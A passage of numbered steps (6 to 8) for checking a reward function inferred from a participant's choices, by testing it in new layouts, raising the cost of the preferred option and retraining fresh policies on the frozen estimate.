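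6. Measure it again in new layouts, where quiet no longer goes with the same shop or the same side of the screen. If agreement drops, the algorithm has learned a place, a position or a habit.
7. Make the preferred option more costly and compare the point at which the participant gives it up with the point that $\hat{R}$ predicts. If the policy picks the right option at ties but switches too early or too late, the direction is right and the strength is wrong, often because of a wrong inverse temperature.
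8. Freeze $\hat{R}$ and train several new policies on it from scratch. If they disagree at the ties, the difference in reward is too small for the training method to pick up. If they head for places that the participant never visited, the reward there is a guess, and the analyst needs demonstrations or comparisons that cover those places.
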